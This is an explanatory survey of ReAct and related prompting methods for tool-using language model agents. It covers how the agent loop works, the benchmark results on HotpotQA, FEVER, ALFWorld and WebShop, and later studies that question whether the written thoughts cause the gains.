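# ReAct and Plan-Observe-Execute Prompting for Language Models with Tools, and Their Limits on Long Tasks

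## What is a tool-using language model agent?

A tool-using language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request for an action, such as a web search or a shell command. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result before writing its next request. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning between actions. In related methods, the model writes a whole plan before acting, or splits a task into parts only after a direct attempt has failed. How well any of these methods works depends on the strength of the model, the length of the task and how the task's parts depend on one another.

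### How a language model continues a text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pieces, or tokens, are short words and fragments of longer ones: "unhappiness" may become "un" and "happiness". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes text generation as a cycle. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, which usually holds 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A selection rule picks one entry. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes hundreds of such rounds, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities in the single rounds:

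p(w_0, ..., w_n) = p(w_0) × p(w_1 | w_0) × ... × p(w_n | w_0, ..., w_(n−1))

Here w_0 to w_n are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". The cycle only adds tokens, so a wrong word stays in the text, and the model computes every later token from text that includes it.

A prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. It usually contains an instruction and sometimes exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. Exemplars guide the output without changing the model, so the same model can solve arithmetic problems with one prompt and carry out tasks in a simulated kitchen with another.

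The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, and the context window is the maximum size of the context. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. The model's response also takes up room in the window. The limit was tight in 2022, when Yao and colleagues noted that tasks with many possible actions could need more exemplars than would fit in the input. Anthropic later announced windows of one million tokens in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

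### From text to tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffold first lists the available tools in the model's context, with each tool's name and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the function and appends the result, called the observation, to the context. It then runs the model again, and the model either makes another call or writes its final answer.

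Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which the model calls a function named get_weather with "San Francisco, CA" as the location, then uses the result to report that it is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never executes anything itself. Either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. The scaffold can therefore refuse a request, and it can end the loop after a set number of steps, as most experiments in this field do. Developers now train models to write tool calls in a fixed format, whereas researchers in 2022 mostly had to demonstrate the format with examples.

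### The formal definition

Yao and colleagues describe the general setup in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a game or a collection of files. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t from the environment and takes an action a_t. Its context at that moment is the record of everything up to then:

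c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

The agent picks its action according to a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action in that context. In the weather example, o_1 is the user's question, a_1 is the call to get_weather and o_2 is the weather report. The context c_2 contains all three, and the action a_2 is the final answer. The trajectory is the full sequence from the first observation to the last action.

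A language model agent's policy is the model together with its prompt. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product of next-token probabilities, as in the formula for a whole text. The agent has no separate decision-making part unless the scaffold adds one.

The context differs from the true state of the environment. An agent in a simulated house learns what a drawer contains only by opening it, and must guess until then. The context can also differ from the full history, because a scaffold may delete old observations or replace them with a summary when the window fills up. The agent then acts on what remains.

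### Reasoning without action, and action without reasoning

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied written reasoning and tool use apart from each other.

The reasoning half is chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. An ordinary exemplar pairs a question with only its answer. A chain-of-thought exemplar includes the intermediate steps before the answer, and the model then writes its own steps for the new question. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the exemplar gave only an answer, but when the exemplar showed its arithmetic, the model correctly worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

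On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. In one control experiment, the model replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as ordinary prompting. Neither extra computation alone nor the recall of relevant knowledge therefore explains the gain, which requires the reasoning steps to be in the context before the model writes the answer.

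The method has two weaknesses that matter for longer tasks. First, one mistake can lead an otherwise sound chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, a Google model, and found that 46% were almost correct apart from something like a calculation error or one missing step. Second, every fact comes from the model's training. Yao and colleagues write that such reasoning "is not grounded in the external world", so a model that misremembers a date cannot look it up.

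Action-only prompting, by contrast, uses exemplars that contain actions and observations but no reasoning. In one exemplar from the ReAct experiments, the task is to find the elevation of the area reached by the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The first two actions search Wikipedia for the orogeny and look up "eastern sector", which leads to the High Plains. A search for that name turns up two regions, so the next search specifies the one in the United States, and the last action submits the answer of 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A person can guess why each command follows from the last result, but the exemplar doesn't explain it, and the model has to choose each command without first writing out its reasoning. Yao and colleagues describe an action-only agent in a household game that failed to recognize that a sink basin held no pepper shaker, and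 kept producing actions that could not work.

Three earlier systems had already connected language models to the web or to robots:

- Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences to answer questions with browser commands, and gave it a fresh context at each step with only a written summary of the steps before.
- Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a robot system that multiplies the language model's probability that a skill is useful by a learned estimate that the skill will succeed from the current position, and then runs the skill with the highest product.
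- Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, fed reports of success or failure, descriptions of the scene and human replies back into a robot planner's prompt, so that the planner could retry or replan where SayCan's assumed that each step had worked.

### Four task shapes

A trajectory is always a single sequence of steps, but the task may have a different structure.

- Chain: the cook fries the onions, adds the tomatoes and lets the sauce simmer. Each step needs the result of the one before, so only one order works.
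- Fork whose parts later join: the tomato sauce and the white sauce do not depend on each other, and two cooks could make them at the same time. The layering needs both, so a failure in either sauce holds it up.
- Conditional branch: the cook asks whether any guest is a vegetarian, and the answer decides between lentils and beef. A plan written before the question has to cover both cases or guess.
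- Search that may need to return to an earlier step: the cook chooses lasagne from several recipes, makes the sauce and then discovers that the oven does not heat. The remedy is to go back to the choice of recipe, which is called backtracking. The cook has to remember what the other recipes were, and to see that the finished sauce will still do for spaghetti.

When a task is a chain of steps, an agent that takes one step at a time can follow its structure exactly. When a task forks, the agent has to finish one part, keep the result in its context while it works on the other, and find that result again when the two parts join. Backtracking is harder because the agent must recognise that an earlier choice was wrong, even though every step since may have gone well. Real tasks mix these shapes, and the agent often cannot tell at the start which of them it faces.

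### The recurring test environments

Much of the early evidence on these methods comes from four test environments.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 113,000 questions collected to test reasoning over more than one Wikipedia article. Some questions must be answered in steps. For example, to give the birth date of Radiohead's singer, the reader must first find out who the singer is. Others ask for a comparison, such as which of two basketball players played for more teams.

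*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text-based household where an agent types commands such as "go to", "open" and "heat" to complete six types of chore. The usual test consists of 134 games in rooms that do not appear in the training games. If a command fails, the agent receives only the reply "Nothing happens".

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys one item. It can return to earlier pages to compare products carefully.

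*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from Minecraft recipes, to provide tasks that contain smaller tasks. To make a beehive, for example, the agent needs planks and honeycomb, which it may have to craft first. The test set has 200 tasks, with recipes two to four levels deep.

WebShop gives partial credit, by this rule:

reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

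Suppose a customer wants waterproof shoes with soft soles, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars. The request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Waterproof shoes in the right colour and price range but with hard soles earn 3/4. The type match lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, even if its attributes fit. Papers report both the average reward, scaled from 0 to 100, and the success rate, which counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. Human experts reached a success rate of 59.6%, so an agent with a success rate well below 100% may still shop as well as a person.

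Results from different papers on the same environment are not always comparable. In ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues gave their ReAct agent examples for the type of chore at hand, while Prasad and colleagues used one standard prompt for all chores, so the agent did not know the type in advance. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 500 instructions, while Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT on 100. Small test sets also make the results less precise. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for 134 ALFWorld games and 5 points for 100 WebShop instructions, so a gap of that size between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

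Researchers still use some of these environments. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates question-answering methods on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes ALFWorld among its tests.

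## How does ReAct work, and what did its first tests show?

In 2022 Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Adding thoughts raised the success rate considerably on tasks in a simulated household and a simulated shop. The gains in question answering were small, and the best scores there came from combining ReAct with reasoning that used no tools.

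### Thoughts as actions

Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, such as searches and clicks. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to

A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible texts in ordinary language, and the symbol ∪ means that the agent may choose from either set. An action from L is a thought. It has no effect on the environment, which returns no observation, so the thought changes only the context:

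c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t)

A search adds both the search and its result to the context, whereas a thought adds only itself. In his research statement, Shunyu Yao writes thoughts in the same notation as tool calls, giving the agent a new action, think[a thought], alongside search[a query].

A thought can help because the model reads it before choosing the next tool call. An action-only agent picks a tool call a with probability π(a | c), where c is the context so far. A ReAct agent first writes a thought z with probability π(z | c), then picks the tool call with probability π(a | c, z). The thought is useful if it makes a good tool call more likely. For example, when an agent has just picked up a knife that it has to clean, a model without a thought must infer from a long list of earlier commands that the search is over and that the sink comes next. In one trajectory from the ReAct experiments,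 the agent first wrote "I need to go to sinkbasin (1) and clean it", so the next command, "go to sinkbasin 1", required hardly any inference.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses a formal model in which thoughts also change neither the state of the environment nor the reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the optimal policy never includes a thought, since an agent that already knows the best action gains nothing from thinking. An agent with a weaker policy may benefit if thinking leads it to a better action.

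L, the space of texts an agent could write, is unlimited, so an agent could hardly learn which texts are useful by trial and error alone. Yao and colleagues therefore relied on what PaLM had already learned from text and showed it a few examples. These were easy to create because people simply solved sample tasks and typed out their thoughts alongside their actions.

### The loop

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, released the code of a scaffold for question answering. In outline, it works like this:

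```
context = instruction + exemplars + question
for i = 1 to 7:
    thought, action = model(context)    # cut off before "Observation i"
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
return an empty answer
```

The cut-off in the third line is essential because the exemplars contain observations, and a model continuing the pattern would generate a made-up observation. The scaffold stops the output before the observation and inserts the real result. If the model leaves out the action or writes it in the wrong format, the scaffold keeps the first line of the output as the thought and runs the model again to get an action.

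The loop stops when the model calls finish. If seven steps pass without that call, the scaffold submits an empty answer. The finish call counts as a step, so the agent can make at most six searches and lookups before it answers. The code uses greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token.

### A worked question

To answer questions using Wikipedia, the agent has three tools. The first, search[entity], returns the first five sentences of the article with that name, or a list of similar titles if there is none. The second, lookup[string], returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like a browser's find function. The third, finish[answer], submits the answer. Yao and colleagues chose these tools over better retrieval systems available in 2022 because they wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and make the model reason about what to look for.

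One of their HotpotQA exemplars mentions a song by the musician Allie Goertz about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom Matt Groening named the character after. A person wrote the solution, which has three steps:

1. The first thought reduces the question to its core. The song is irrelevant, and the agent only needs to find out where Milhouse's name comes from. It calls search[Milhouse] and receives an introduction that names the character's creator and voice actor.
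2. The second thought notes that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer and suggests looking for the words "named after". The call lookup[named after] returns a sentence about the US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous.
3. The third thought takes the name from that sentence and concludes that it answers the question. The agent calls finish[Richard Nixon].

Other exemplars use thoughts to plan at the start what to search for and in which order, to work out which of two magazines is older by comparing their dates (1844 and 1989), or to pick a film from the list of similar titles after a search fails.

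### Dense and sparse thoughts

In question answering, the exemplars have a thought before every tool call. Such dense thoughts suit tasks where most of the difficulty is in the reasoning and only a few tool calls are needed.

A household chore in ALFWorld can take more than 50 commands, and many of them, such as going to the next cabinet, need no new reasoning. For ALFWorld and WebShop, Yao and colleagues therefore used sparse thoughts, which the model writes only at the most relevant points, deciding for itself when to do so. In a prompt example about putting a clean lettuce on the dining table, the first thought divides the chore into finding the lettuce, washing it and putting it down. The second lists likely places to look, starting with the fridge. Three commands follow before the next thought, which is that the agent has found the lettuce and must now take it.

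When the model writes a line that begins with "think:", the household scaffold returns "OK." and runs the model again. The code that Yao released ends an unfinished attempt after 49 turns. Each thought counts as a turn, so it leaves the agent with one fewer command.

### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on question answering with HotpotQA and on fact-checking with FEVER, where the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information. The prompts contained six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more did not improve the results. The researchers made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of these examples. Removing the thoughts left an action-only prompt, and removing the actions and observations left a chain-of-thought prompt. The standard prompt kept only the questions and answers.

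| Method with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Action-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then sampled chain-of-thought | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Sampled chain-of-thought, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the stored answer. On this measure, ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA than standard prompting, in which the model answers immediately without looking anything up. The differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The released code tests the model on 500 of the 7,405 validation questions, and a result near 29% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. *ReAct Prompting* lists 29.4% for PaLM with ReAct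 on 500 questions, 2 points above the figure in the table.

ReAct had a clearer advantage over chain-of-thought on FEVER, where a small factual detail often decides the answer. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain-of-thought, the model stated that the film was made in 2010 and accepted the claim. The action-only agent searched for the film but also accepted the claim. The ReAct agent wrote down the year from the article, 2007, and rejected the claim.

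Relying on retrieved text can also make an agent too cautious. Given the claim that Soyuz belonged to the American space program, the ReAct agent searched for both. Neither article mentioned the other subject, so the agent answered that it had too little information, when the correct answer was that the claim is false. Chain-of-thought reasoning identified Soyuz as Russian but wrongly treated cooperation on the International Space Station as support for the claim.

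All the prompting methods scored far below the specialised systems of the time, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. According to Yao and colleagues, those systems were trained on about 140,000 and 90,000 examples respectively.

### Switching between memory and search

Two combinations of ReAct with self-consistency scored best. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. The researchers sampled 21 chains for each question at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model sometimes pick a token other than the most probable one, so the chains differ.

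The first combination starts with ReAct. If the agent has not submitted an answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, the scaffold uses the majority answer from the sampled chains. This combination scored highest on HotpotQA.

The second combination starts with the sampled chains. If the most common answer appears in fewer than half of them (ten or fewer of 21), the scaffold switches to ReAct. Wide disagreement suggests the model does not know the relevant facts and needs to look them up. This combination scored highest on FEVER.

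Both switching rules use signs of trouble that a scaffold can detect without knowing the correct answer. The combinations also save computation, because they needed only three to five sampled chains to match self-consistency with 21. But much of the gain over plain ReAct came from sampling. Self-consistency alone reached 33.4% on HotpotQA, and adding ReAct contributed 1.7 points there and 4.2 on FEVER.

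### How the attempts failed

ReAct and chain-of-thought scored similarly on HotpotQA. To understand why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method and sorted the incorrect ones into four categories.

| Cause of failure | ReAct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47 | 16 |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
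| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Right answer, but different from the stored one | 29 | 28 |

Chain-of-thought failed mostly because the model made facts up. For example, when asked what year an organisation in the Bronx first published a certain scientific journal, it answered 1916 without any supporting reasoning, but the reference answer was 1909. The researchers found no made-up facts in the failed ReAct trajectories. False facts or reasoning also appeared in 14% of the correct answers produced by chain-of-thought and 6% of those produced by ReAct. If only correct answers with sound reasoning count, chain-of-thought scored about 25% across all questions and ReAct about 26%.

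Reasoning errors were much more common among the ReAct failures. In one case, the question listed nine *Hairspray* cast members and asked for the middle name of an actress who had appeared with them. The agent planned to search for all nine and began with Harvey Fierstein, then Linda Hart. Yao and colleagues think the fixed sequence of thought, action and observation left the model less freedom to reason. They also found that the agent often kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions, an error that occurred only with ReAct. They suspected that greedy decoding was partly responsible and suggested beam search, which compares several possible continuations, as a remedy.

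Uninformative searches accounted for 23% of the failures. An agent that searched for "goddess frigg" received only a list of similar titles, because no article has that exact name. Useless results often disrupted the agent's reasoning, and it then struggled to reformulate its thoughts.

Allowing more steps did not solve these problems. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct's results did not improve when it was allowed more than seven steps on HotpotQA or more than five on FEVER. An agent that is repeating itself will keep doing so if given more steps.

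The last category shows how strict the exact-match measure was. Asked the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, the agent answered "Israeli", but the stored answer was "Israel-American". Counting such answers as correct would raise both methods' scores to nearly 50% but hardly affect the comparison between them, since the problem was equally common in both.

### Results in the simulated household

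For ALFWorld, the researchers wrote three exemplars for each of the six types of chore. Each prompt contained two of them, and varying the choice and order gave six prompts per type. ReAct completed an average of 57% of the 134 test games across these prompts. The best ReAct prompt reached 71% and the worst 48%, while the best action-only prompt reached 45%.

The average is a fairer guide to what a new user could have expected, because the researchers picked out the best prompt by its score on the test games. Thoughts still helped with all six prompts, with relative gains over the matching action-only prompts of 33% to 90% and a mean of 62%. Success rates varied from 48% to 71% depending on the exemplars, even though all of them had the same format. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later challenged the role of the thoughts and attributed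 the success to the similarity between exemplars and test tasks.

One game, in which the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop, illustrates the difference that Yao and colleagues saw. The action-only agent found a knife but tried to wash it while standing at a countertop, and the game replied that nothing happened. The agent then walked between the three countertops, repeating the same failed commands until the attempt ended. The ReAct agent wrote down each subgoal as it worked, took the knife to the sink, washed it and put it on a countertop. But it had passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them, and succeeded because the knife was in plain sight.

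The researchers also compared ReAct with BUTLER, an agent that had learned by imitation from about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore. BUTLER's best result was 37%, lower than that of ReAct, which used a large language model and only two exemplars. Micheli and Fleuret had done far better than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2, a much smaller model than ReAct's, on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left this agent out of the comparison because it had trained on all the types of chore together.

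### Does the content of the thoughts matter?

The ALFWorld gain could have come just from reminding the model of its current goal. To test this, Yao and colleagues wrote a second set of exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, the robot system that fed reports about the environment back to its planner. Their thoughts described only the state of the environment and what remained to be done. A thought came before almost every command, often in the same words, and "First I need to find a lettuce" appears four times in the lettuce exemplar. The thoughts no longer included common-sense guesses about where a lettuce might be.

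The best of these prompts completed 53% of the games, against 71% for ReAct, and the averages were 48% and 57%. The averages for each type of chore show a more mixed picture:

| Chore | ReAct, average (%) | Inner Monologue style, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 65 | 55 |
| Clean an object first | 39 | 59 |
| Heat an object first | 83 | 60 |
| Cool an object first | 76 | 55 |
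| Examine an object under a lamp | 55 | 23 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 24 | 24 |

ReAct had the largest lead when the agent had to examine an object under a lamp, but did considerably worse when it had to clean something. Yao and colleagues observed that agents with the restricted thoughts often misjudged whether a subgoal was complete and did not know where to look for objects. In the knife game, such an agent set out to find "a clean knife", as if it had already been washed. It put an unwashed knife on the countertop and then kept repeating the same command.

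The experiment changed both what the thoughts contained and how often they appeared. Frequency may matter in itself. In the released code, each thought uses a turn, so if the PaLM experiments counted turns the same way, an agent that wrote a thought before every command had about half its turns left for acting. The gap between 71% and 53% therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better reasoning.

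Chores with two objects were the hardest for ReAct, and some later agents have also found them difficult. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that the success rates of its baseline methods ranged from 20% for chores with two objects to 95% for simply moving one.

People could also correct the agent by editing its written thoughts. Yao and colleagues describe a failed ALFWorld game in which one of the agent's thoughts contained a false statement. When a person edited that thought and a later one, the agent completed the task. Correcting a conventional reinforcement learning agent would have required changing its parameters or dictating its actions one by one.

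### Results in the simulated shop

Given a single example, the ReAct agent bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 WebShop tasks, compared with 30.1% for the action-only agent and 59.6% for human experts. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two agents. An agent trained by imitation on 1,012 human trajectories succeeded in 29.1% of tasks, and reinforcement learning on another 10,587 instructions did not improve that rate.

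The average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 62.3 to 66.6, a smaller gain than in the success rate. This suggests that many of the new successes were purchases in which the action-only agent had come close but missed a requirement. Yao and colleagues saw that thoughts helped the model connect an instruction with the options on a product page.

In one task, the customer wanted a 16-pack of freeze-dried banana chips with apple and cinnamon. The action-only agent clicked on the first search result, a pack of 100 strawberry and banana snacks, bought it without choosing a flavour, and scored 0.125. The ReAct agent compared three products in a thought, opened the third, selected the right flavour and size, and got a perfect score. In its last thought, it recommended a pack of six, but it then clicked on the correct pack of 16.

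The human experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often. Prompted agents still found both difficult.

The same prompts also worked with GPT-3, although neither model was better on every task. According to *ReAct Prompting*, GPT-3 completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 70.9% for PaLM, and the two scored about the same on HotpotQA. GPT-3 did worse than PaLM on WebShop, at 35.8%, and on FEVER, at 54%. PaLM reached 62.2% on the sample of 500 FEVER claims.

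### Fine-tuning smaller models

Prompting alone did not make ReAct work well with small models. At 8 and 62 billion parameters, PaLM did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with standard, chain-of-thought or action-only prompting. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, reversed the order, and ReAct gave the best results of the four methods. The researchers had PaLM-540B answer questions with ReAct, collected 3,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them in full, including the thoughts. They did the same for the other three methods. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed all the prompting methods at 62 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model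 outperformed all of them at 540 billion.

The two methods without tools gained much less. Yao and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on answers alone or on chains of thought mainly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them possibly false. Training on trajectories with tool calls teaches it how to find facts, which also helps with questions the training examples do not cover. The experiment used only HotpotQA, so it did not show whether the same holds for long sequences of household commands.

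Yao and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a next step, and researchers now use ALFWorld and WebShop to train agents this way. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) uses models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, the largest less than a seventieth the size of PaLM-540B. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) allows its agents 15 turns for a purchase and 50 for a household chore, almost the same chore limit as in the original ReAct code.

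## Do the written thoughts cause the success?

ReAct's early results showed that agents did better with thoughts, but not why. In 2024 three researchers at Arizona State University rewrote the ALFWorld exemplars. GPT models mostly did as well or better when the thoughts were moved or emptied of content. Every model failed almost completely when the exemplars came from another type of chore. Experiments from 2026 on models trained to reason found a closer link between thought and action. In one, replacing the thought alone often changed the action.

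### The 2024 experiment

Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati, in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, started from the released ReAct prompts and changed only the exemplars. They tested two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 test games. To limit costs, they tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 games, ten for each type of chore. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added a newer version of GPT-4, an action-only prompt and tests in WebShop.

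These were the main changes to the exemplars:

- Thoughts at the start: one long thought before the first command replaced all the others. An agent can't know in advance where it will find an apple, so "Now I find an apple (3)" became "Once I find an apple".
- Placebo: every thought became "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- Failures: the exemplar included two commands that did not work. The printed example contains no thoughts at all.
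- Explained failures: a thought after each failed command gave the reason, such as not holding the apple.
- Synonyms: a fridge became a refrigerator and a cabinet a cupboard, but only in the exemplars. The game kept its usual names.
- Another chore: one or both exemplars showed a different type of chore from the one the agent had to do.

The models copied the pattern of the exemplars and wrote no thoughts if the exemplars had none. Each change therefore also affected what the agent wrote during the game.

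| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (%) | GPT-4, older (%) | GPT-4, newer (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
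| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues concluded that ReAct succeeds because the model imitates exemplars that closely resemble the task, not because of the placement or content of the thoughts.

### What the results support

The evidence against interleaving is fairly strong for the GPT models. The older GPT-4 won 26 of 60 games when all the thoughts came at the start, compared with 14 when they were interleaved, and both GPT-3.5 models also improved. Claude won four fewer games with the thoughts at the start, which could easily be due to chance.

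In one game, a ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It wrote that it needed another shelf because the first was empty, then that it needed an empty one because the second already had a mug on it. It failed, while the agent with a single thought at the start succeeded. The gain may also have a simpler cause. The experiment kept the ReAct scaffold, in which each thought uses up a turn, so an agent that thinks only once has more turns left for searching.

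The newer GPT-4 scored 70.0% without thoughts and 26.7% with them. This is the most damaging result for ReAct, but the other models' results do not clearly show the same pattern. Both GPT-3.5 models did better with one thought at the start than with none, by 12 and 18 percentage points, so the problem for them seems to have been where the thoughts appeared.

Placebo thoughts affected the models differently. They left GPT-3.5-Turbo's score about the same and raised the older GPT-4's from 23.3% to 36.6%. The effect on GPT-3.5-Instruct is harder to judge because its ReAct score was 44.7% in the 2024 preprint and 50.7% in the published version, so placebo thoughts lowered it by either 4 or 10 points. Claude fell from 34 wins to 18, which is too large a drop to be chance. It also scored only 30% with explained failures, but 53.3% when the exemplars contained failures and no thoughts. The content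 of the thoughts clearly affected Claude's performance, which contradicts the general conclusion.

The printed confidence intervals are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. Their widths correspond to samples of 100 games, whereas these models played 60.

### How much depended on the exemplars

When both exemplars showed another type of chore, no model won more than 6.6% of its games. But these mismatched exemplars often left out information the agent needed. An agent that had to heat something saw only examples of putting objects somewhere, and the prompt had no list of commands, so the agent could not know the correct wording for the "heat" command. A single matching exemplar was enough for Claude to reach 60%.

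A further test gives better evidence that GPT-3.5-Instruct was copying a sequence of steps, because missing commands can't explain all the failures. The model saw examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do the same with two. This required no new command, yet its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it saw examples of heating an object and only had to put one somewhere, the rate fell from 18% to 0%.

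The synonym test is flawed because its substitutions also changed letters inside other words, turning "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 1.6% with these exemplars, but GPT-3.5-Instruct still reached 47.6%. A model that copied the exemplar would have used "oballpointpen" instead of "open" on the fridge, and the game does not accept that command. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles ordinary synonyms.

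Some failures had more to do with format than with planning. GPT-4o scored 0% in ALFWorld because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the scaffold could not parse its output. Claude also scored 0% until the researchers told it to give only one action at a time. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. In WebShop, no model succeeded in more than 9% of tasks with any prompt, although GPT-3 had reached 35.8% in the original ReAct experiments. These scores are too low to rank the prompts. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the original test tasks resembled the exemplars, and that this resemblance was lost when they chose shopping instructions at random.

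### Do thoughts help models trained to reason?

The 2024 experiment tested three claims together: that thoughts help, that interleaving them with actions helps, and that their content explains the action. Newer experiments can test these claims separately more easily, because many models now write thoughts without copying them from exemplars, and researchers can switch the reasoning off.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave an agent a small file system with three log files. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first observation showed which files were locked. After every second command, a background job switched the lock of a random file and reported which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out whether a file was locked by counting the switches since its last known state.

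Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. With reasoning before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Both models also completed the task more often with reasoning.

The gain is smaller in other settings. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests a system of several agents on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Removing the tool for writing thoughts lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Even without the tool, the system solved far more puzzles than a single call with chain-of-thought prompting, which solved 30%. Most of its advantage came from dividing the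 work and running code to check the answers.

Thinking can also make agents worse at some tasks. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus controlled agents in simulated physical environments. Thinking before each action improved their overall results in perception and planning, but made them significantly worse at precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

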